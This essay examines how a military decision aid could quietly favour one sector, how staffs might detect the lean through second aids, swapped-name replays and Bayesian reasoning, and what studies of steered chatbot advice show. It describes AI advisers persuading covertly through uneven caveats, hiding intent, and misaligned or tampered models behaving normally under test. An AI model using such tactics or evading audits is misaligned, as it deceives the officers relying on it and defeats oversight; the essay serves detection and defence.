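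The advice also had its effect without changing people's estimates much. When participants leaned slightly one way and the AI disagreed, they shifted their estimate by about eight percentage points. The same shift would take an officer from thinking there was a 45 percent chance that North needed the load more to thinking there was a 53 percent chance, which is enough to send the truck North.

### Options the aid never shows

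So far the officer has been able to see both sectors. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026), by a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, considers an aid that decides which options reach the commander at all. It distinguishes this from automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. In the triage trap, the system has already removed the alternatives, and the commander can only approve the target on the screen.

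Talbert's evidence is mostly illustrative. In one illustration, from a training exercise, an AI system monitoring hotel cameras lost a man who left by a side exit with his head lowered and a simple disguise. Nothing had malfunctioned. The system ranked that camera's feed below others with more confident matches, and an analyst found the man only by rewinding the footage after another sensor suggested that he had gone. The episode shows how a person can recover a missing option, though here the analyst needed a clue from outside the system.

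A staff that audits only the aid's recommendations would miss this kind of lean completely. Suppose forty equally urgent resupply requests arrive each day, twenty from each sector, and the aid shows the officer ten. If six are from North and four from South, the officer may approve all ten and be right each time, so the log will contain no doubtful decision. To find the lean, the staff would need a list of all the requests, including the thirty that never appeared. By the earlier arithmetic, about 150 displayed requests, or two weeks' worth, would then probably reveal it.

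Requests exist outside the aid because units have to send them. Targets and courses of action are not submitted this way, so when the aid generates these options itself, the staff have no complete list to check against. They would have to search for options independently to see what the aid had missed.

Talbert proposes several safeguards. The person who finds a target should not also authorise the strike. The system should hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement. Questioning a target should be as easy as approving it, and whoever authorises a strike should first explain in one sentence why the target qualifies. Most importantly, doctrine should specify when a system must show competing hypotheses and alternative targets.

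Several of these would do little against a skewed aid. An officer can easily write a sound sentence in favour of North, because North's claim is a good one. Separating finder from approver adds a second person, but both may be looking at the same shortlist. The duty to show alternatives would help more, since it puts South back on the screen. But the aid would still choose which alternatives to show, and a weak alternative can make the favoured option look better. A staff could guard against that by having someone read a few randomly chosen discarded options each day.

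### A second aid

The most obvious resource a staff has that a single officer lacks is a second system to compare with the first. With two systems, the staff can check for a lean without knowing what share of the loads North deserves. It looks only at close calls where the two aids disagree. If neither leans, each should back North in about half of those cases, whatever that share is.

Suppose the first aid backs North in 60 percent of close calls and the second, which is honest, does so in 50 percent. If their choices are otherwise unrelated, they disagree half the time, and the first aid backs North in 60 percent of the disagreements. The staff then needs 153 disagreements, or 306 close calls, to detect the lean. If both aids mostly follow the same facts and agree four times in five, the lean accounts for a much larger share of their disagreements. The first aid then backs North in three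 quarters of them, and the staff needs only about 23 disagreements, or 115 close calls.

All this assumes that the second aid has no lean. If it has half the first aid's lean and the two still agree four times in five, the staff needs about 485 close calls to detect the first aid's lean. If it has the same lean as the first, comparing the two will never reveal it.

Different language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the one third expected from random guessing. Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so an armed force that bought the two best models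 available might get less independent advice than one that bought two worse models.

Voting among models does not remove shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, but identifying which one required an answer key.

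Evidence about forecasts is closer to what a commander needs, because forecasts can be wrong in a particular direction. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All three overestimated the chance that events would happen, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro gives as the usual range among human forecasters. The models are now old, and part of the correlation comes from the measure itself, since any two cautious forecasters will be wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. The overestimation shared by all three models is harder to attribute to the measure.

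A staff could choose a second aid that differs from its first. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested a way to measure how much models differ using only their output. A file-compression program saves space by exploiting repeated patterns, so if it can compress two models' answers much better together than separately, the answers share patterns. Tieman and Markou measured this for every pair among 38 models, after correcting for the mix of characters each model used, and compared the results with the pairs' shared errors on ten unrelated benchmarks.

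The pairs with the least in common shared about half as many errors above chance as the pairs with the most in common (0.086 against 0.167, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum). Differences in the meaning of the answers predicted almost nothing about shared errors, so a staff that chose a second aid because its advice sounded different might gain no independence. Even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance, and Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether choosing models with little in common improves a system that combines them.

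These studies counted wrong answers to questions with known correct answers, and models that share errors about law or physics don't necessarily share a preference for North. Two models might well both lean toward North if they learned to do so from similar text. A lean caused by a quirk in one developer's training, or by sabotage of one model, would be much less likely to appear in both. A second aid is therefore useful against some leans but not others, and the staff won't know in advance which kind it faces.

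### When the advisers agree

A second aid also affects the officers who read its advice. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 people in Japan advice from one, three or five AI advisers on questions such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each adviser was right 70 percent of the time. In two of the three tasks, participants with three advisers were more accurate than those with one. Five advisers brought no further gain.

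Unanimous advice made participants more likely to give up correct answers. On the income task, participants who were right when most of a three-adviser panel was wrong kept their answer 60 percent of the time if one adviser dissented and 21 percent if the panel was unanimous. The other two tasks showed smaller gaps in the same direction. With five advisers, the advice still made participants more accurate when one adviser dissented, but not when the panel split three to two.

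These advisers were simple statistical models that Tsuchiya and Baba had selected to give varied predictions, so their agreement was more informative than agreement between two similar language models would be. If two aids in a headquarters share a lean towards North, they will agree on North in close calls, and an officer inclined to send the truck South will be more likely to switch to North than with one aid. The same pair could be useful to an analyst who counts their disagreements at the end of the month but harmful to an officer who sees both recommendations before deciding.

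A person can serve as the second opinion instead. If an officer decided a sample of close calls without seeing the aid's recommendations, the staff could compare the officer's decisions with the aid's, just as it would compare two aids. The officer may have a lean too, perhaps from serving in North, but several officers would probably not all have the same one. This takes time that a small staff may not have.

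### Replaying cases and reviewing them

A staff could also rerun old cases through the aid with the sector names swapped, so that South's stocks and expected fighting appear under North's name and vice versa. An unbiased aid should then recommend the other name, but one that leans towards the name North will sometimes recommend North both times.

Replaying decisions with North and South swapped reveals a lean in far fewer cases than counting live decisions does. An aid that followed the facts in four close calls out of five and chose North regardless in the fifth would give North 60 percent of close calls. Replaying 25 of them would produce about five pairs in which it chose North twice and none in which it chose South twice. Each case is compared only with its own swapped version, so the staff doesn't need to know who deserved the load or how the battle turned out.

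Replay works if the lean depends on something the staff can swap, such as a sector's name. But if the aid favours sectors that use a certain kind of shell, its preference will follow the shells when the names are swapped and look like sound judgement. The staff would have to guess that shell type mattered and vary that instead. A sabotaged model that behaves normally in tests might also behave normally in a replay, unless the replayed cases looked exactly like live ones.

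An after-action review, held once an operation has ended, gives a staff the time that its officers lacked during the fighting. But reviewers usually start from something that went wrong. If South ran out of shells and lost a position, they will look at the last few allocations, find that each was reasonable given the reports available, and perhaps recommend better reporting from South. To find a lean, they would have to pull every close call from the campaign, including those nobody complained about, and tally where the trucks went.

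## Noticing and resisting steered advice

A reviewer usually won't tally an aid's close calls until somebody suspects the aid. The best evidence on whether anyone would become suspicious comes from civilian experiments, in which researchers have for more than a decade given people useful help that secretly favoured one product, opinion or group.

The early work concerned search engines. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2015 report that biased search results could shift voting preferences, by up to 80 percent in some demographic groups, without the voters' knowledge. Researchers have since been able to use chatbots to test advisers that can reply to users.

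### The sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to each choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Some used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. For each query, the chatbot's search tool returned the five best matches, and the software marked one at random as sponsored.

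Because books were marked as sponsored at random, a sponsored book was on average as good a match as the other four. A reader who took it made a defensible choice, like an officer who sends a truck North in a close call. Without steering, people would have picked a sponsored book about one time in five.

The shop had five versions, one with a search page and four with chatbots. The search page and the first chatbot both listed sponsored books first, and that chatbot described every book in neutral language. The second chatbot was told to persuade people to take the sponsored books. The third had the same instructions and was also told to hide its intent. The fourth was also told to persuade, but participants received a warning that it would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label appeared beside those books.

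| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | about 12% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral wording | 26.8% | about 10% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 14.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | at least 35% |

The figures marked "about" or "at least" are inferences from the researchers' detection score. That score is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored, and it is zero for anyone who reported no bias.

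The persuading chatbot nearly tripled how often people chose a sponsored book, yet fewer than one in four of its users reported any bias. Even that figure overstates detection, because about one in ten users of the neutral chatbot also reported bias. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the hidden version raised the choice rate by about 14 points and reports of bias by only about five.

Users who suspected bias could usually identify the promoted books. When users of the persuading chatbot reported bias, 80 percent of the books they named were sponsored, compared with 68 percent for the chatbot that hid its intent. Most detection failures therefore came from users not suspecting that the chatbot favoured any books.

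The steered readers also showed little regret about their choices. Salvi and colleagues offered everyone a dollar in place of the book, and between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant difference between versions. After the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in each of the three persuading versions, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept the book. A commander would probably learn just as little about an aid's bias by asking officers whether they were happy with its advice.

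### How the chatbots steered

The chatbots seldom lied. They made up claims only three percentage points more often when describing sponsored books than when describing other books. They used superlatives and emotional language 96 points more often for sponsored books, but nearly every conversation included such language, so it could not explain why some people were swayed and others were not.

The way a chatbot described the alternatives best predicted whether people chose the sponsored book. They were about 21 points more likely to choose it when the chatbot attached more caveats and warnings to the other books than to the sponsored one. Flat, perfunctory descriptions of the alternatives came next, at about 19 points. The models adapted these tactics to each conversation, so the associations do not prove that the tactics caused the choice.

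An ammunition aid could do the same without making a false statement. It might mention that South's stock report is six hours old and that the road there is under observation, but omit that the same is true of North. An officer who checked each sentence would find no errors.

Hiding their intent made the chatbots harder to catch but also less influential. They wrote more evenly about the alternatives, and the choice rate dropped by 20 points. A designer who wanted an aid to go unnoticed would face a similar trade-off if the aid had to persuade officers by argument. But an aid that drafts orders may not have to argue, because approving an order is easier than changing it.

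The result for the neutral chatbot is somewhat reassuring, because listing a sponsored book first moved the choice rate only to 27 percent, a little above chance. But a reader can look over five books, while a busy staff may see only the top of a ranked list.

### Moved, with no change of opinion about the adviser

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) found that steered people did not form a higher opinion of the adviser, so a questionnaire measuring that opinion may not reveal the steering. The study's 240 participants, all with some investing experience, ranked three pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with a chatbot and ranked them again. The researchers had picked stocks that were about equally attractive, and the participants' first rankings included every possible order.

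Before each conversation, the software assigned the chatbot one of the six possible rankings in rotation, and the chatbot argued for it as its own judgement. For half of the participants, it tied its arguments to their job, age, income, household and values. In that group, 59 percent changed their ranking, compared with 35 percent of the others, and participants moved further towards the chatbot's ranking. Both groups received the same recommendation and the same evidence for it.

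Participants who received the tailored arguments said that the chatbot had influenced them more, but they did not rate it as more correct, trustworthy or intelligent than the others did. Participants who started furthest from the chatbot's ranking moved the most towards it, though they judged the chatbot less correct. Adapting the chatbot's manner of speech to the user's personality had no reliable effect on decisions.

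Here people could see the adviser's position next to their own on the screen, but they could not tell that it wasn't based on any judgement. An officer who asks an aid "Why North?" is in much the same situation, and an aid that has the commander's plan and the staff's past orders would have plenty of material for a tailored answer.

People can also take on an adviser's leaning while doing their own work. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, had 2,582 people write about public issues with an AI assistant whose suggested sentence completions favoured one side. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The attitudes people expressed in their writing and in a later survey moved towards the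 assistant's position. Most were unaware that the suggestions were biased.

Longer exposure to biased AI advice also seems to bias people's own judgements. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged in each of 300 trials whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's verdict. They changed their answer in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed, and their own judgements became more biased. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* bases the conclusion in its title on a simulated medical task in which people first followed a fictitious system's biased advice and then worked without it.

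This weakens the check in which an officer decides some close calls without seeing the aid's advice. After three months of working with the aid, the officer may lean North in blind decisions as well, and the comparison would then show agreement. Someone who has not been using the aid should make the blind decisions.

### Knowing about a bias and following it anyway

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 participants screen job candidates for sixteen occupations. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. The researchers signalled race through names and club memberships, and matched the main candidates on qualifications. Participants who had no AI advice, or advice that favoured no racial group, chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates.

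In the most severe version, the simulated AI recommended only White candidates for high-status jobs and only non-White candidates for low-status jobs, or the reverse, and participants followed its recommendations up to 90 percent of the time. Milder biases produced smaller shifts in the same direction. Previous hiring experience made no difference. Participants who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant resisted the bias better but were still vulnerable in some conditions.

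The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) interprets the gap between 90 percent and the AI's 100 percent as a sign that some people recognised the bias and did not fully act on it. They may have, but the gap is weak evidence of that, because some participants will have preferred a particular résumé or picked carelessly, without thinking about race.

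In these results, people did not need to agree with a bias to adopt it, and the advice worked whether it matched common stereotypes or contradicted them. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* similarly reports that an AI could strengthen or reverse people's usual gender associations. An officer with no fondness for North, or even one who served in South, might therefore be no harder to steer than anyone else.

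A study of writers gave clearer evidence that people can notice a distortion without resisting it. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 2,939 people to write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help, and had other people guess what the writers were like. With AI help, the writers came across as more opinionated, more competent and more privileged than without it. The writers objected to many of these distortions, but still preferred the AI's text even after the researchers pointed them out.

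Röttger and colleagues then used their data to train models that score AI writing, to favour text with fewer of the distortions. This worked, but people accepted the resulting text less often. An armed force that chose between two decision aids by asking which one its officers liked could end up with the more slanted one.

### What warnings do

Telling people about a lean may not protect them from it. In the bookshop, people chose sponsored books 55.5 percent of the time with the warning and labels, compared with 61.2 percent without them, but the difference was not statistically significant. Williams-Ceci's team warned some people about the biased suggestions before they wrote and told others afterwards. Neither reduced the shift in attitudes.

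A warning did help in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), though in an unexpected way. In the study, 150 people planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a chatbot that manipulated them at ten set points. It flattered them, claimed human memories, introduced topics they had not raised, gave harmful advice, or praised one product over a rival. Participants could flag any message that looked manipulative. For some of them, an animated dog also barked when a separate program detected manipulation, and asked a question that they could answer or dismiss.

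Eighty percent of participants flagged nothing. The barking-dog warning did not make people more likely to flag anything or to say afterwards that the chatbot had manipulated them, but it did change their choices. Participants followed the manipulated suggestions 71.7 percent of the time without a warning and 53.7 percent of the time with the dismissable warning. For instance, when the chatbot praised a hotel that had a lower rating and a higher price than its neighbour, half of the unwarned group chose it, compared with 13 percent of the group given the barking-dog warning.

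So people resisted manipulation more without noticing it more, at least by the researchers' measures. They may have chosen more carefully and then forgotten why, or they may have been less inclined to agree. The compliance rate covers only the manipulated suggestions, so it cannot distinguish better discernment from general reluctance. About a third of the dog's alerts came at points where the script contained no manipulation. If people also rejected more honest suggestions at those points, the loss of good advice offset some of the benefit. With thirty people in each group, the effect sizes are also uncertain.

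Two other warnings were less effective. Participants who read about the five tricks beforehand complied about 60 percent of the time, which was not significantly less often than the unwarned group after correction for multiple comparisons. Those who had to type a reply to the dog before going on complied 63 percent of the time. The required writing added no detectable benefit, and may have annoyed people enough to cancel the effect of the alert. This result is relevant to Talbert's proposal that whoever authorises a strike should first write a sentence explaining it.

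A warning most likely worked for the hotel and not for the books because the hotel had an alternative that people could check. A person who paused could look up the ratings and see that the other hotel was better and cheaper. A sponsored book suited the person's request about as well as the next one, and the label gave no reason to prefer a different title. A close call between North and South is like the choice between books, so an officer who received the alert "this aid may favour North" and reopened the stock reports would find nothing there to settle the choice.

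Warnings can also make people reject sound advice. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,144 Americans who each held a view on economic policy that most academic economists reject. They discussed it with ChatGPT, which argued for the economists' position. Some had first read that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed towards the opposing political party. ChatGPT persuaded those participants less, although its argument had not changed.

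Unlike the bookshop's warning, the political warning named an opponent. People may discount an adviser more readily when they believe it works for the other side than when they believe it works for a shop. Telling officers that an enemy had tampered with an aid would probably make them resist its good advice as well as its bad.

### Accepting less evidence

Unlike these experiments, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) measured how much evidence people wanted before they agreed. Its 290 British participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of sixteen words, which could include words planted to mislead. Some participants worked alone. Others received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time, with or without an explanation. Another group had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Everyone did ten rounds with feedback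 and ten without.

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, but they did in criterion, meaning here the amount of evidence a person needed before saying that a theme was present. The criterion was 0.19 lower in people who received only a recommendation and 0.34 lower in those who also received an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had about the same criterion as those who worked alone, but took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those given only a recommendation.

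A person with a sensitivity (d′) of 1 and a criterion of 1.16, the baseline in Benk and Miller's statistical model, would accept about 5 percent of the absent themes and recognise 25 percent of those present. Lowering the criterion by 0.34, to 0.82, would raise these figures to about 9 percent and 37 percent. A score that pools both kinds of mistake can hide this change, because the person accepts more absent themes but misses fewer present ones.

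The AI in this experiment did not favour anybody, so the shift is a side effect of being given recommendations at all. It still matters for a biased aid, because if officers who receive recommendations require less evidence before they act, such an aid can sway them more easily. The criterion also continued to fall between the first ten rounds and the last ten for people given plain or explained recommendations, which suggests that it might keep falling with use, though twenty rounds are too few to show where it would stop.

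Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their criterion was no stricter. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. These "experts" were members of the public who knew more about the task, however, and the researchers call for tests with professionals. The result gives a reason to doubt that expertise protects against this shift, though it doesn't establish that a logistics officer with fifteen years of practice would be affected as much as a lieutenant.

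### When people saw the bias or corrected it

People can often tell which way a chatbot leans when the subject is politics. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026), participants checked headlines with a bot that either shared their politics or did not, then rated how far its views were from their own. The ratings differed clearly between the two groups, though with much overlap. People have long practice in spotting political sides. However, *Beyond Western Politics* (2025) describes an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which people who talked with a politically biased model tended to adopt opinions that matched its bias, so recognizing a model's lean may not be enough to resist it.

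Showing people many outputs at once also helps. *GLEaN* (2026) tested composite portraits and a table as ways of presenting the biases of a system that generates pictures from text. Participants in both groups detected substantial bias, and their trust in AI outputs fell. They did not have to spot the bias in any single picture. A staff could apply the same idea with little effort by having its software display, next to each recommendation, where the last fifty close loads went. The display would not show what the right share was, but the staff could see the actual share and question it.

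*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) is the only one of these studies to use records from professionals at work. On a recruitment platform, recruiters who searched by hand produced lists of candidates that were fairer between men and women than the lists the AI produced alone, and more human deliberation was associated with fairer results. The data come from ordinary use, so the recruiters who deliberated longer may have differed in other ways. They may also have corrected the balance without suspecting a problem with the software.

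In the labelling experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), people with favourable attitudes to AI corrected fewer of its errors. The sceptics were also more accurate overall, which suggests that they weren't simply rejecting whatever the AI proposed. Bonus payments for good performance had no consistent effect. However, the AI's errors were not slanted in anyone's favour, and participants could check them against company reports.

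### From shoppers to officers

Officers would probably do better than these participants. The shoppers had no training, spent about eleven minutes on the task and stood to lose a few dollars. A logistics officer has spent years on the subject and knows that people may die if the shells go to the wrong place. The West Point cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as civilians did, which is some evidence that the military population is different.

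It is less clear how much each of these advantages helps. Hiring experience did not protect Wilson and colleagues' participants, and bonuses did not help Beck's participants, although a small bonus is a poor substitute for the responsibilities of command. In the stock experiment, less experienced investors seemed more susceptible, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis. Expertise should also help less in close calls, because further scrutiny cannot settle them.

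Single-session studies could overstate or understate the effect. Salvi and colleagues say that repeated use might build trust and strengthen it, or make people more sceptical. An officer sees hundreds of recommendations and so has a record that a shopper lacks, but the officer's standards and habits could also shift towards the aid's over that time.

The absence of a staff is probably the most serious gap. If five officers each used the persuading chatbot and noticed bias independently, at the bookshop's rate of 22.3 percent, the chance that at least one would notice is about 72 percent. The same calculation gives 55 percent for the chatbot that hid its intent. These chances are much higher than the individual rates, but false alarms also become more likely. About 10 percent of the neutral chatbot's users reported bias, so a staff of five using it would contain at least one suspicious officer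 about 40 percent of the time. A single complaint is therefore only weak evidence of bias. The calculations also assume that officers notice bias independently, which they will not do if they share a briefing and a screen.

Unlike any of the experiments, a headquarters has somebody with a reason to object. Nobody in the bookshop experiment spoke for the unsponsored books, whereas South's commander wants ammunition and will say so loudly. That should make the staff more likely to investigate, though North's commander complains as well, and a staff soon learns to discount both.

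The officers' task is also harder because the bias in these experiments was large and present throughout the session. The persuading chatbot praised the sponsored book effusively in almost every conversation and wrote 67 more words about it than about the others, yet more than three quarters of its users reported nothing. The most severe hiring bias was total. Officers would have much less to notice in an aid that gives North 60 percent of the close calls and uses the same flat prose throughout.

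It was also easier for a reader who felt pushed towards a book to imagine who benefited. Most online shoppers know that sellers pay for prominence, whereas an officer who felt pushed towards North would have to think of an explanation.

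## Suspecting the system's aims

Shoppers who sensed bias in a chatbot could usually name the promoted book, and could quickly have guessed who gained from the promotion. An officer who finds that the advice keeps favoring North in close decisions still doesn't know why. The officer might blame South's stock reports, the contractor, an enemy or the aid itself. Which of these comes to mind depends partly on what the officer trusted in the first place.

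### What people trust in a machine

The usual way of dividing up trust in machines comes from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, which distinguishes performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable and predictable it is. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people use it as the designers intended.

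A logistics officer might trust the ammunition aid because it has been right nine times in ten (performance), because it weighs stocks, roads and expected fighting sensibly (process), or because the Army bought it to get shells to the units that need them (purpose).

The scheme draws on research into trust between people. In one influential account, we trust others for their ability, integrity (keeping to principles we accept) and benevolence (having motives aligned with ours). Lee and See match ability with performance, integrity with process and benevolence with purpose.

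The match between benevolence and purpose is the loosest. Benevolence is a colleague's own trait, but Lee and See treat a machine's purpose as its designers' intentions, because automation itself "lacks intentionality". That account works well for a pump controller, but an aid can be misaligned even when its designers meant well and the officer uses it as they intended. The officer would then have good grounds for trusting its purpose, in Lee and See's sense, and would still be wrong to trust the aid.

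Officers also get their beliefs about purpose early and from other people. In Muir and Moray's pasteurisation experiment, operators who had read a description of what the automation was for began with high trust in its purpose, before they had seen it do anything. Lee and See think people can also infer how a machine operates from what it does, and what its designers intended from how it operates. With a skewed aid, these inferences would mostly reassure the officer, because nine recommendations in ten are right and the tenth looks defensible.

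Officers could be readier to think about a system's motives than they were in 2004, because an aid can now answer "Why North?" in fluent English. Lee and See note that people may attribute intentions to automation as it becomes more sophisticated and takes on human traits such as speech. They are more likely to do so with such an aid than with a pump, although an officer may well attribute good intentions to it.

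### What the questionnaires ask

Lee and See describe one experiment, from 1992, in which participants rated their trust in a simulated pasteurisation plant separately on each of the three grounds. Changes in the plant's performance affected the performance ratings most, and the presence of a fault affected the process ratings most. It is unsurprising that neither mainly affected the purpose ratings, since nobody doubted the plant's purpose. Still, the results suggest that watching a machine fail mostly teaches people about its competence.

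Some questionnaires do include items about intentions. The checklist that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, one of the most widely used in the field, includes statements that the system is deceptive and that it behaves in an underhanded manner. Another item covers suspicion of the system's "intent, action, or outputs", so an officer who thought the stock reports were wrong and one who thought the aid was working against South could both agree with it. Researchers also commonly combine the answers into one score, which hides the few items that might have distinguished the two officers.

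The military experiments on advice mainly measured behaviour. The West Point survey asked whether AI in general is "sinister", but not whether the adviser on the screen was. Judging by their published descriptions, none of these studies asked participants whose goals the adviser served. Future studies could easily fill much of this gap by asking participants, after a run of bad advice, why they think the system gave it, and sorting the answers by cause.

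### Explanations that compete

Officers who notice a lean in the system's advice might still attribute it to the wrong cause, though nobody has tested this. Most of the possible explanations are innocent, and the familiar hostile ones involve an outsider. All of these are easier to believe than the idea that the software is pursuing an objective nobody gave it. So even when the software's own objective is the real cause, a sensible officer would settle on another explanation.

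The supply of other explanations is certainly large. The table gives an example of each for the two sectors.

| Cause of the lean towards North | How it could work | What would cure it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Reports overstate South's stocks | Better reports |
| Sensors | Drones see the enemy facing North more clearly | More surveillance of South's front |
| Doctrine or orders | A rule gives doubtful cases to North | Nothing, if the commander wants the rule |
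| A badly set objective | The contractor told the aid to maximise completed deliveries, and North has the better road | A new setting |
| Vendor tuning | An update made the aid favour units that resemble North's | Another update |
| Tampering | An enemy altered the model | Removing the model and finding the intruder |
| The system's own aims | Training rewarded something that sending shells North happens to satisfy | Retraining or replacing the model, and checking its other work |

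Doctrine is easy to overlook as a source of bias because the bias is intended. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual for Aegis, which warned sailors that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might malfunction. If time was short and they received no correct response, they were to assume that the contact was an enemy. Engagements under that rule would be biased toward treating contacts as enemies even if every machine worked and every sailor obeyed orders.

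The badly set objective and the system's own aims are hard to tell apart. In both cases the aid pursues something other than what the commander wants, so both fit the definition of a skewed aid. But somebody typed the delivery target into the settings, where others can read it. An objective that a model picked up in training isn't written down anywhere, so the officer can infer it only from the model's behaviour.

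Different causes can also produce the same output. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, Judge Rita Lin treats it as undisputed that language models can diverge from their trainers' goals, and adds that they can reflect skewed or mistaken judgements in their training data. An officer reading a recommendation for North could not tell which cause had produced it.

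### How likely the true explanation looks

Bayes' rule shows how far a lean should move an officer's suspicion. Suppose that one aid in a hundred is misaligned, that a staff would see a lean in 80 percent of misaligned aids, and that ordinary causes or chance would also produce a visible lean in 10 percent of honest ones. These figures are invented. Then

P(misaligned | lean) = (0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99) ≈ 0.075

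If 10 of 1,000 aids are misaligned, and 8 of those show a lean along with 99 of the 990 honest ones, an officer who blames every lean on an ordinary cause will be right 99 times in 107. That officer will also miss all eight of the misaligned aids that anyone had a chance of catching.

Better evidence changes this quickly. Suppose the staff checks the stock reports, the sensor coverage and the commander's orders, and that these checks would explain nine in ten of the leans in honest aids but none in misaligned ones. Suppose the staff then replays some close calls labelled as an exercise, and the lean disappears, as it would with 40 percent of the remaining misaligned aids but only 2 percent of the remaining honest ones.

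| What the staff has found | Misaligned aids left | Honest aids left | Chance that the aid is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| A lean | 8 | 99 | 7.5% |
| No ordinary cause for the lean | 8 | about 10 | 45% |
| The lean disappears in an exercise | about 3 | about 0.2 | 94% |

Once the staff is sure that the lean exists, it needs evidence that one cause would produce and the others would not. Counting another thousand truckloads cannot distinguish a misaligned aid from a bad stock report, but comparing headquarters could help. If the cause is South's paperwork, headquarters elsewhere that use the same model should see no such lean. If they do see one, the cause probably lies in the model, though vendor tuning and training data remain possible causes.

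Tampering is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because a tampered model, like a misaligned one, might behave well in exercises. If tampering were as common as misalignment and produced the same signs, the final figure in the table would drop from 94 percent to just under half.

The results also depend heavily on the prior. With a prior of 10 percent, the lean alone would raise the chance of misalignment to 47 percent, and with a prior of one in a thousand, to less than 1 percent. Nobody can estimate the prior well, since there is no documented case of a fielded military aid with a skew. How the staff found the lean matters too. A staff that tests twenty possible leans at the 5 percent level will find one in most honest aids, as shown earlier, and a lean found that way leaves the chance of misalignment below 2 percent.

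So the pessimistic argument is right that a true suspicion would usually look unlikely at first, though its last step is weaker. A 7.5 percent chance that the aid is pursuing a different objective is too low to justify accusing it, but if a sector's ammunition depends on the answer, it is high enough to justify spending an afternoon replaying old cases. Officers already treat other risks this way, and will send a patrol to check for an ambush even when an ambush is unlikely.

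This reply assumes that the officer already gives misalignment some probability. An officer who takes for granted that software has no objectives beyond its designers' gives misalignment zero probability, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability of zero. When the ordinary explanations fail, that officer will look for another ordinary explanation. A short briefing on how training can go wrong might therefore improve attribution more than a lot of general advice to be sceptical.

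### Patriot in 2003

The Patriot missile system is an example of how people look for the cause of a machine's repeated mistake. Kahn and colleagues count three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot during the 2003 Iraq war. In one, coalition forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site. In the other two, Patriot misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died.

Patriot crews had been taught to rely on the system. It had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War, and Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default mode. Critics said that training consisted of rote drills and gave operators little practice in judgement. Kahn and colleagues quote a description of operators as biased towards "trusting the system without question". In some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, which required a person to confirm the engagement, and a person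 confirmed it even though the aircraft had been wrongly identified.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005, two years after the deaths. It concluded that a series of failures, "some human and some machine", had combined to cause them. It considered the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software badly suited to the mission.

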